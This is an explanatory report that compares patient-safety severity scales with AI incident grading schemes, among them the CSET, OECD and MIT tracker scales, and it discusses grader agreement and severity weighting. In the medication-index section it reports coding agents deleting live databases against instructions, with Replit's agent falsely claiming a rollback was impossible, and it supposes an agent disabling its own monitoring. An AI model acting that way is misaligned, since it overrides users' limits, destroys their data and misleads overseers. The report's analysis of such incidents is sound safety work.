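Some events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, are on the American list whatever their outcome. In January 2027 the Joint Commission will adopt a list of 28 events from the National Quality Forum, a US standards body, and add three about violence against staff. According to the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026), nine of the 28 count regardless of outcome, while the other 19, which include medication errors, count only if they seriously harm the patient. A swab left inside a patient after surgery will count even if it does no damage, but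 a tenfold insulin overdose that does the patient no harm won't.

Under the American policy, a hospital must analyse every sentinel event but doesn't have to report any of them to the Joint Commission, though many states have their own reporting rules. England has moved in nearly the opposite direction, with broad duties to record incidents and tell patients but few requirements to investigate.

| Rules | Whom the hospital must tell | What it must investigate |
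|---|---|---|
| England, 2015 | The commissioner within two working days, and the patient or family as soon as possible | Every serious incident |
| England now | The national database about all safety incidents, the patient or family if harm is moderate or worse, and outside bodies about certain events | Certain deaths, with some other cases going to outside investigators |
| Joint Commission | The patient and family, but not necessarily the Joint Commission | Every sentinel event |

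The English rule about moderate harm is the duty of candour, which legally requires telling patients when their care has harmed them and apologising. It survived because patients need to know what happened to them even if the hospital has seen the same error many times. Severity is a reasonable threshold for telling patients, but a weaker guide to whether an investigation will find anything new, which depends on how well the hospital already understands the cause.

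Under the 2015 framework, a hospital had to both notify its commissioner of any incident labelled "serious" and start an investigation. Removing the label ended many repetitive investigations, but also the routine notices to commissioners about severe harm. NHS England could restore the notices without the investigations by asking hospitals to tell their regional board about each permanent injury and explain how they chose to respond.

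## How are AI incidents graded today?

Most published grades for AI incidents come from outsiders working only from news reports, whereas hospital staff grade their own incidents and can check the patient's chart. Unlike the legal definitions of a serious incident, these AI grades don't oblige anyone to act. Researchers use them to sort a large archive and to see which harms are growing.

AI incidents are usually archived in the AI Incident Database. It includes near misses as well as actual harm, but it has no official severity scale. Instead, it hosts several sets of labels, because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently.

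### Georgetown's two schemes

In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began labelling incidents from the AI Incident Database. Under its first scheme, CSET gave each of 100 incidents one overall grade. The database's *CSETv0* page lists the definitions and results.

| Grade | What happened, or nearly happened | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
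| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Injuries, or a material effect on money, property, politics or civil liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Critical | Many people killed, or serious national or global disruption | At most 1 |
| Unclear | Too little information to choose | 16 |

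Each grade from "minor" upwards covers both harm that occurred and harm that nearly occurred. A car that kills a pedestrian and one that just misses could both be graded "severe". Annotators used a separate field to record whether the harm had actually occurred, but marked it "unclear" for 44 of the 100 incidents. They recorded deaths in eight incidents, but no more than seven were graded severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident had a lower grade or none.

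CSET's second scheme, set out in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), has no overall grade. Hoffmann and Frase first ask whether an incident involved AI harm, meaning that a person, place or thing was harmed, or put at risk of harm, as a direct result of what an AI system did. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff hadn't set its brakes after a maintenance check. This doesn't count, because the train's AI didn't cause the crash. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 does count, because its software was slow to recognise her.

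The scheme then separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. It also separates harm that occurred (a "harm event") from harm that reasonably could have occurred (a "harm issue"). Suppose a self-driving car misses red lights when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, that is a near miss, which is one kind of harm issue. If the junction is empty, the failure is still a harm issue, because the same fault could hurt someone another day.

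CSET's annotators disagreed more about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera filming a Scottish football match kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might say this only disappointed the fans, while others might say it caused the referee emotional distress. When CSET applied the scheme to the database, it gave up separating actual from possible intangible harm, partly because the reports had too little detail. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and the number of people affected to future work.

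### The OECD's terms

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also separates actual from potential harm, but it ranks each by seriousness. It classes events that cause actual harm as incidents, serious incidents or disasters, and events that could cause harm as hazards or serious hazards. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society.

The OECD's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened, so if a pedestrian jumps clear of a self-driving car, the event isn't an incident under the OECD's definition, though the AI Incident Database would record it as one. Two archives using different definitions could therefore report different totals for the same events.

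In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework that uses the same definition and is meant as a benchmark across countries and industries. According to the AI Incident Database, the framework prompted work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, the European and international standards bodies. A shared form should make reports easier to compare, but people can still disagree about what counts as "serious". Sidhu and colleagues find that AI still has no standard system for classifying incidents.

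### The MIT tracker's five levels

The most detailed grades come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the whole database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. The model, a version of Claude Sonnet, reads the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. It also writes a short reason for each rating so that people can trace errors.

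The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius based the original ten kinds of harm on CSET's categories. Five are tangible: injury or death, financial loss, and damage to property, to infrastructure or to the environment. The other five are intangible: harmful content, discrimination, rights violations, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

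The levels have numerical criteria where the harm is easy to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using a closely related scale, drawn from the work of CSET and Mylius. These are the scale's upper three levels for two kinds of harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
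| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

A single death gets the highest grade on the medication index, but on the five-level AI scale it would be "substantial", the middle level. The medication index measures harm to one patient, whereas an AI scale has to cover events that kill thousands. The drawback is that the levels become very wide. An accident that kills 150 people and an attack that kills 900,000 are both "severe". As Saeri and colleagues describe the scale, a loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

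The lowest level on the MIT scale, "negligible", is also broad because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A car narrowly missing a pedestrian could be rated 1 for physical harm, the same as a leak of personal data that put no one in physical danger.

### Why a 3 for privacy isn't a 3 for injury

Mylius's levels only rank incidents within one kind of harm, and Mylius doesn't claim that a level means the same thing in every category. A 3 for financial loss is worse than a 2 for financial loss, but nobody has established that it is as bad as a 3 for privacy. Comparing the two would require a judgement about how much money a loss of privacy is worth, and the criteria for each category don't include one.

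Treating the human and financial thresholds at the same level of Saeri and colleagues' scale as equivalent would imply that a life is worth less in a larger disaster. "Substantial" starts at one casualty or $1 million, or $1 million per casualty. "Catastrophic" starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, a tenth as much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across categories. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks the same level.

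This makes some of the tracker's summaries hard to interpret. Its MIT AI Risk Initiative timeline lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. An incident with a 3 for toxic content and a 1 for everything else would rank above one whose highest rating is a 2 for physical injury. That ordering makes sense only if a 3 for content is worse than a 2 for injury, which the scale doesn't establish. Anyone comparing different kinds of harm would do better to look at each category separately and state how they weigh one against another.

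### Checking the classifier

In early spot-checks, Mylius found that severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points. A few were much further off, sometimes because the news reports were sparse or contradictory. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later, more formal test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each of ten incidents, giving 100 pairs of ratings. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final ratings. The MIT team compared eight language models' ratings with these.

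The reviewers agreed poorly with one another on severity, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31. Many of the ratings were probably 1, since few incidents involve all ten kinds of harm, and this may have lowered the kappa. Even so, the result gives little reason to trust one person's rating of a single incident.

Several models matched or exceeded 0.31, and the tracker now describes its agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts, which is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models, because the agreed ratings should contain fewer individual mistakes than either reviewer's first attempt. A fairer test would compare each model with one reviewer at a time, or compare both the models and a third reviewer with the agreed ratings.

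The team also tested consistency by running each model three times on the same incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best at matching the humans on severity, but across all the labels it repeated its own answers only 69% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. The team plans a larger study and will hold back some human-rated incidents to check future versions of the tracker.

### What the ratings show

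*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 involved malicious actors, 314 involved failures or limitations of AI systems, and 243 involved discrimination or toxic content. Only 24 were classed as socioeconomic and environmental harm.

According to the tracker's timeline, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable or incapable systems fell. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page reports that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Some of this growth could come from heavier press coverage or wider use of AI. The tracker's pages recommend treating such trends as indicative.

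Ratings for some kinds of harm barely vary. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page, an earlier summary of the ratings, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues use Gini indices, a standard measure of inequality, to find the kinds of harm whose ratings are most concentrated. Environmental harm has one of the highest indices. The researchers suggest that concentrated categories may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. But a category can also be concentrated because almost every incident in it is negligible, so the index doesn't show which kinds of harm are worst.

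### Adding up severity for driverless cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds together the severity grades of 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, using a weight for each severity level. It adapts the weights from a US scale for road crashes.

| Grade | Weight | Incidents | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
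| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest two tiers contain 96% of the incidents. Abraham and colleagues added up the weights for each month, fitted a straight line to the totals, and found a rise of 0.011 points a month (*p* = 0.078). If there were no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 8% of the time. That is weak evidence, and it misses the usual 5% cut-off. The number of incidents showed no clear trend (*p* = 0.775), so Abraham and colleagues suggest that incidents may be becoming more serious but not more common.

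Other figures from Abraham and colleagues cast doubt on this. The plain count rose by 0.006 incidents a month, about 1% of its monthly average. The weighted total rose by about 0.8% of its average, so the typical incident wasn't getting more severe. A second model in the same paper, designed for count data, also showed a clear rise in the number of incidents (*p* = 0.007). They say the two results aren't directly comparable because the models measure time in different units, but changing the units doesn't change a *p*-value.

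The grades are a bigger problem. The three "substantial" incidents were a case in which the Waze navigation app was implicated during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software, and a crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber in 2018, weren't graded "severe". Abraham and colleagues point out that they took the grades from a field for national security impact, which doesn't measure physical injury.

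Regrading those two crashes to a weight of 50 each would reverse the trend, because both happened early in the period. By a rough calculation, the slope would change from +0.011 to about −0.005 points a month. The apparent increase in severity therefore depends on the grades of two of the 75 incidents.

Weighted totals are often unstable when data are sparse. A high weight has no effect while the top tier is empty, but the first incident in that tier can dominate the total. One severe incident would have added 50 points to a ten-year total of 180. Researchers can still use weights, but they should publish the number of incidents in each tier and check whether the trend holds when one or two incidents move to another tier.

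### What news reports leave out

The reports also have gaps that better weights wouldn't fix. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions within ten days, and Abraham and colleagues used these reports to check the news-based record. From January 2019 to February 2025, monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. When Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, its officially reported collisions fell to almost zero, but incidents in the news-based record rose because of the press coverage.

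News reports often omit how many people an incident harmed or how badly. A story about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice might describe one patient but not how many others received the same answer. A grader can then choose "negligible" because nobody reported other injuries, or guess at the wider harm. CSET's early scheme included an "unclear" option, which at least separated missing information from minor harm.

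Causation is also hard for outsiders to establish. Hoffmann and Frase count a harm as AI harm only if it wouldn't have happened without the AI system's behaviour. This test is stricter than the medication index, which includes errors that "may have contributed to" harm. Reporters rarely have the technical records needed to apply it. If a car crashes with driver-assistance software switched on, the severity of the injuries might be clear, but the news may not reveal whether the software failed, the driver ignored a warning, or both.

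AI incident records include few near misses. Only 15 of the 100 incidents in CSET's first scheme were near misses, whereas about 93% of medication error reports at Al-Noor, the hospital in Mecca, were about errors that never reached a patient. A pharmacist can report a wrong dose that nobody took, but a journalist is unlikely to hear about an AI agent's faulty command if an engineer stops it in time. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. Hoffmann and Frase add that the database probably omits failures that occur before a product's release, and that over 99% of its reports in 2023 were in English.

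### One incident or many?

Even with complete information, the editors of an incident database have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses a Dutch scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. Editors could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

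The choice between one entry per fault and one per crash affects the grades as well as the count. Suppose a fault in driving software kills 120 people in 120 separate crashes. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, a single entry for the fault would be "severe" because it caused more than 99 deaths, while an entry for each crash would give 120 "substantial" incidents. Under Abraham and colleagues' weights, the same deaths would score 50 as one entry and 1,200 as 120 entries.

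Some harms don't fit either method. A recommendation system might spread misinformation across a country without measurably harming any one person. Paeth and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database records such cases, but that they are among the hardest to analyse and compare. The MIT scale rates individual incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

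The database's editors have proposed recording repeated failures as "variants", meaning incidents with the same cause, similar harm and the same AI system as an earlier one. An archive could then keep an entry for each crash and link all the entries to one fault. If it also recorded how many people each crash harmed, users could grade the fault as a whole or each crash separately without counting the same deaths twice.

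## How well does the medication index fit AI failures?

An AI company or archive could borrow the medication index instead of designing a new scale. The company or archive would first have to reword the nine categories, because NCC MERP wrote them about "the patient" and counts only harm to that patient's body or mind.

### The nine categories in AI terms

The table below is an unofficial adaptation of the medication index, meant as an illustration. It replaces the patient with any person or system the failure could harm, and counts damage to money, data and legal rights as harm. The examples involve a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision.

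| Category | AI failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A known weakness could cause a failure but hasn't yet | The agent has permission to delete live data |
| B | The system goes wrong, but something stops the output or action before it takes effect | An engineer rejects the agent's delete command |
| C | The failure takes effect but does no harm | The agent deletes a file that nobody needs |
| D | People have to check for harm or step in to prevent it | Engineers restore a deleted table before any customer needs it |
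| E | The failure may have contributed to temporary harm that someone had to put right | Customers lose access for an hour |
| F | The failure may have contributed to temporary harm that took long or specialist work to repair | Specialists spend two weeks rebuilding the data |
| G | The failure may have contributed to permanent harm | Nobody can recover the data |
| H | Someone needs emergency treatment to stay alive | A hospital loses its allergy records, and a patient nearly dies of a reaction |
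| I | The failure may have contributed to a death | The patient dies |

Category F originally meant a hospital stay, which has no exact counterpart outside medicine. Categories H and I still refer to human life, because calling a company's collapse after data loss a "death" would rank a bankruptcy with a fatality. The drawback is that harm to money, data or rights can never be rated above G, however many people suffer it.

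### Four failures, graded

Careful graders could disagree about each of these real cases.

| Failure | Suggested category | Other defensible choices |
|---|---|---|
| A man poisons himself after consulting a chatbot | F | No error |
| A coding agent deletes a company's database | E | D or G |
| Lawyers file a brief with invented citations | D | B, E or G |
| A tax authority wrongly accuses families of fraud | G | E or F for some families |

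*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after leaving. On the medication index, this case falls in category F, which covers temporary harm with a hospital stay.

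It is less clear that the chatbot made an error. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they thought the advice to swap chloride for bromide was probably about something else, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. One grader could treat the missing warning as an error of omission, while another could decide that a correct answer about cleaning isn't an error. In response to questions for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to terms that rule out using the company's services for diagnosis or treatment. Those terms may affect who is liable, but not how badly the man was hurt.

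In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, despite instructions not to change anything. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", which would be category G. But Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, and LatestLY reproduces a post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". That makes the failure category E, or D if he restored everything before anyone needed it.

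The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. If he had believed it and given up, the loss could have become permanent. The index has no place to record this false report, which may be the most worrying part of the case.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the judge, who fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. The grade depends on whom the error could have harmed. If the danger was a wrong ruling, the airline's lawyers caught the error in time, which suggests B. But the passenger's lawyers had already acted on the false citations, and other people had to step in, which suggests D. Counting the fine as harm gives E, or G on a very literal reading of permanent harm, because nobody will pay the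 money back. The passenger lost his case because he had sued too late, but a grader who didn't know that might blame the citations.

The accusations in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal injured nobody physically, but some families lost their children to foster care. Paeth and colleagues note that the scandal was serious enough to make the government resign. The original index would count the parents' psychological injuries but not their debts or the violation of their rights. In the adapted version, lasting damage to a family is a G, while the harm to a family that quickly got its money back might be an E or F. Even this version ranks the whole scandal below a single cardiac arrest with a full recovery, because the arrest is an H, which outranks G.

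### What carries over well

The index's distinction between errors that reach the patient and errors that don't applies to AI failures almost unchanged. An engineer who rejects an agent's delete command does the same job as a pharmacist who corrects a prescription. *Identifying Harm Events in Clinical Care through Medical Narratives* (2017) makes category B more useful by separating errors that chance stopped from errors that staff caught. When an engineer rejects the command, the company gets some evidence that its safeguard works, which it wouldn't get if the command failed because the network dropped.

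Counting omissions is useful too, because users may not notice that a chatbot has left out a warning. Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about 50 common medicines and found its answers 76.7% complete on average. That figure doesn't show whether the missing information mattered, which a severity grade is meant to show. Senngam (2025), in *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, asked three chatbots 76 Thai questions about medicines. High-risk answers were rare, but all three chatbots failed to recommend contraception to someone taking a medicine that required it, an omission that could harm a fetus.

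Graders can place omissions almost anywhere on the scale. The examples in *Identifying Harm Events in Clinical Care through Medical Narratives* run from a multivitamin that nobody ordered (C) to a heart drug that nobody restarted after surgery (I). Choosing the exact grade is harder. In *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians graded the harm from omissions in 100 AI answers on a five-point scale. They gave the same grade to 69 answers and were within one grade of each other on 98, but kappa was only 0.33, partly because most grades were 0 or 1.

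The phrase "may have contributed" also suits AI, since the evidence is often incomplete. Without the conversation log, no one can tell whether the bromide case meets CSET's stricter test of causation. An archive can show how certain the link is by marking each cause as "known" or "potential", as in one of the label sets that Paeth and colleagues describe.

Finally, category A gives people somewhere to report a hazard before it hurts anyone. Replit's agent could reach live data while it was working on unfinished software. After the deletion, the company began automatically separating live data from software in development, a change that a hazard report might have prompted earlier. But general-purpose models have many known weaknesses, such as inventing citations. Reports of these would soon fill category A unless reporters had to name a specific setting in which the weakness could do damage.

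### Medication scales in tests of AI advice

Researchers have already used patient-safety scales to grade language models' medical advice, mostly in tests where no patient followed it. Under a strict reading of the medication index, errors in those tests could rate no worse than a B, so the researchers grade potential harm instead.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a language model review the medicines of 277 real patients. The model flagged every patient who had a problem, but its full output was correct for only 46.9% of patients. A clinician graded its failures on the WHO harm levels, assuming someone followed its advice without checking it. They expected no harm from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. One failure was potentially severe: the model recommended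 stopping a heart drug at once without recognising that it controlled the patient's heart rate. None was likely to kill. Normand and colleagues caution that medication reviews may offer fewer chances for disaster than emergency care does. The grades also rest on one person's judgement.

The NCC MERP index itself appears in Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, which tests whether language models can spot dangerous mistakes by AI agents working in patient records. Ghafouri took correct records of completed tasks and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient or a tenfold dose. Fixed rules then sorted the errors into four tiers:

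- A and B became "no plausible patient effect".
- C and D became errors that reach the patient but need monitoring at most.
- E and F became temporary harm.
- G to I became permanent harm, life support or death.

Merging A and B this way changes their meaning. In a hospital, B includes lethal overdoses that a pharmacist catches, whereas Ghafouri's lowest tier covers only errors that couldn't plausibly affect anyone. The top tier also combines permanent injury and death. It contained just 12 of the 416 errors, and no clinician reviewed the grades.

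Ghafouri's results show why a severity count should come with a false-alarm rate. When six models saw only the agents' final answers, they missed just 11% of the top-tier errors but flagged 56% of the correct records. Once they could see the agents' actions and the data those actions returned, they missed 3% of top-tier errors and flagged 7% of correct records in one version of the test.

Severity tiers can also reveal a pattern that an overall error rate would hide. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, which covered medical advice of all kinds, models repeated on average 58.4% of a doctor's mildly harmful recommendations and 32.1% of the potentially fatal ones, a lower rate but still alarming. Keeping only the recommendations that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs cut the figure for potentially fatal advice to 5.3%.

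Rewording a scale of actual harm to cover potential harm can make its levels overlap. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a physician graded GPT-4's errors on an AHRQ scale that the researchers had adapted in this way. Levels 4 and 5 both mention lifelong bodily or psychological injury, so a grader could justify either level for the same error.

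### Where the index breaks down

The index grades one error in one patient, so it can't show how often a chatbot repeats the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions about medicines a day, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, for a total of 100 dangerous answers a day. Someone who grades one of them might record an F, but that grade wouldn't show that there were 99 others.

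Other harm is spread too thinly across people to grade in any one of them. Paeth and colleagues discuss an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. Each viewer's case would probably rate no higher than a C, and that grade would stay the same across a million viewers, even if together the cases damaged an election. Harm can also build up in one person, as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusion a little more each day without any single answer looking terrible.

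Developers often can't see the outcome of a failure. A hospital can examine its patient, but a chatbot company doesn't know whether a user ate the sodium bromide or cleaned with it. Automated monitors can also miss faults in the service itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that doesn't know what happened needs an "unknown" option, like the "unclear" grade in CSET's first scheme, so that it doesn't have to choose category C.

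Malicious users create a different problem, because the first step in using the index is to decide whether there was an error. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, the software may have worked as its makers intended. A grader who applied the index literally would find no error and choose A, the same grade as a weakness that has never hurt anyone. Treating the missing safeguard as an omission would allow a higher grade, but it assumes that the developer should have prevented the fraud, which people often dispute.

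It can also take days to learn whether harm is permanent. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. More than 30 hours later, the cloud provider still couldn't say whether the data could be restored, though Botcrawl reports that it eventually was. A provisional G would then have become an E or F. Some failures are irreversible before they do any obvious harm. If an agent publishes 10,000 medical records by mistake, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, but a grader who doesn't count lost privacy as harm would choose C.

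The index is weakest on failures that do no damage but reveal a dangerous tendency. If an agent tries to switch off its own monitoring during a test and the test environment blocks it, the failure is only a Category B. Grading potential harm may not help, because the test environment might contain nothing worth damaging, and the concern is what the same model would do elsewhere. California's SB 53 already covers some deception by models before any harm occurs, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but the medication index has no equivalent.

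### A profile instead of a single grade

Many of these problems arise because one letter has to summarise several facts. An incident report could instead give each failure a profile, with separate entries for reach, depth (how badly the failure hurt the people worst affected), the number affected, reversibility and recurrence. These are possible profiles for the four cases.

| | Poisoning | Database | Court filing | Benefits scandal |
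|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The user acted on the advice | Live data | The court | Families |
| Depth | Psychosis and three weeks in hospital | Temporary loss of business data | Extra work and a fine | Debt and children in foster care |
| Number affected | One known | One company, perhaps its customers | The people involved in one case | Thousands of families |
| Reversible? | Apparently | Yes | Mostly | Not for every family |
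| Recurrence | Doctors got a similar answer | Other agents have done the same | Other lawyers have done the same | The same system affected many families |

The recurrence row connects the PocketOS database deletion to earlier incidents. A month before it, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 2.5 years of data from an online course platform during a server migration, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Three different coding products had now deleted live data in under a year. That pattern, which three separate letter grades wouldn't show, suggests that the access companies give these agents is part of the problem.

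A profile can also be very short. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores medical answers from 0 to 5 in several risk categories, with examples based partly on the NCC MERP index. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, while suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. The overall grade is the highest score in any category, not the sum, because the scores are only ordinal. A separate count shows how many kinds of risk were present. An answer with one grave fault gets the same overall grade as an answer with that fault and four lesser ones in other categories, but a lower count.

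Longer profiles are harder to use. Five entries with four levels each allow 1,024 combinations, compared with the medication index's nine letters. Profiles also leave many pairs of cases without a clear order. The benefits scandal is at least as bad as the court filing on every row, so it is worse however one weighs the rows. But the poisoning did deeper harm to one person, while the database deletion may have affected many customers, so neither is clearly worse.

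More entries also give graders more chances to disagree. If two graders agree on each of five entries 80% of the time, and agreement on one entry is independent of agreement on the others, their full profiles will match only 33% of the time. Even with 90% agreement per entry, they will match only 59% of the time.

Real agreement can be much lower when the entries call for clinical judgement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a mental-health chatbot's replies on several factors. The reliability of a single expert's rating, where 1 is perfect, was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised these only to 0.41 and 0.37. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies. Their disagreements consistently reflected different clinical approaches, so adding more raters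 might not produce a real consensus.

*DistressBench* (2026) shows that a fine-grained label can be very unreliable. Three clinicians rated the safety of 492 individual chatbot replies on a three-point scale, and they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance (kappa was about 0.03). The researchers withdrew those labels. Some of the benchmark's other low kappas were less worrying because they reflected the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because most ratings fall into one category. The same could happen with a rarely used entry in an incident profile, such as "irreversible".

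Neither study tested a profile like the one above, but some of its entries should be easier to agree on. Reach and the number affected are mostly questions of fact, though the answers may not be known at first. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that the number harmed and the reversibility of the harm could wait for a follow-up report, and that reporters should mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. PocketOS could then have listed reversibility as "unknown" on the first day, instead of guessing between E and G.

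## How should AI evaluations weight errors by severity?

A profile describes one failure at a time, but anyone choosing between two AI systems has to compare many errors. One way is to give each error the weight for its severity tier and add up the weights. As in the example of the two hospital wards, the choice of weights can change which system looks safer.

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same cases. Each of the last three columns gives the systems' error totals under a different set of weights for mild, moderate and severe errors, and a lower total is better.

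| System | Mild | Moderate | Severe | 1:2:4 | 1:8:24 | 1:10:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 1 | 28 | 60 | 140 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 61 | 215 |

System B looks much safer with weights of 1:2:4, and system A looks much safer with 1:10:100. With 1:8:24 they are almost level.

A makes 15 more mild errors and one more moderate error than B, while B makes one more severe error. A therefore has the higher weighted total if one severe error weighs less than 15 mild errors and one moderate error combined. The tiers don't determine whether it should weigh less, because they only rank severe errors above moderate ones. Counting errors at each cut-off doesn't give a consistent ranking either, because A has more errors overall (23 against 8), both have 3 errors that are moderate or worse, and B has more severe errors (2 against 1).

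The right weights may also depend on who uses the system. A pharmacist who checks every answer might catch both of B's severe errors but waste hours correcting A's mild ones, while a patient at home has nobody to catch either system's errors.

### Weights from measured harm

Health researchers have tried to base weights on what happens to patients. AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90) combines a hospital's rates of several complications into one score, which US government programmes have used to help set hospital payments. Older versions counted every complication equally, so the common ones dominated. In one version, accidental cuts during procedures made up 43.9% of the score and broken hips 0.18%.

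Zrelak, Utter and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, calculated a harm weight for each complication. They followed Medicare patients who had the complication and similar patients who didn't for up to a year, and measured how much more often the first group died, returned to hospital or needed long-term care. They then multiplied the excess rate of each harm by a "disutility", a number from 0 (no loss to the patient) to 1 (death).

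For example, patients who had respiratory failure after surgery were 18.6 percentage points more likely to die within 180 days, which adds 0.186 to the complication's weight. They were also 14 points more likely to need a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, but this adds only 0.016 because a tracheostomy has a disutility of 0.114. The remaining harms bring the total to 0.222, most of which is due to deaths.

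The harm weights in AHRQ's *Patient Safety Indicator 90 (PSI 90)* (2025) range from 0.057 for bleeding after surgery to 0.358 for kidney injury that requires dialysis. AHRQ multiplies each weight by how common the complication is. Zrelak and colleagues calculated that adding harm to the formula cut bleeding's share of the score from 25.7% to 8.5% and raised the share for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 12.0% to 21.6%.

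These weights still involve judgement. Some harms had no published disutility, so 11 clinicians ranked the harms and a researcher used the rankings to estimate the missing values. The team then changed several disutilities that seemed too high. An extra day in hospital has a disutility of 0.0003, or about one day out of the eight years that an average Medicare patient, aged 71, could expect to live. For a 30-year-old, the same day would be a much smaller share of the years lost by dying.

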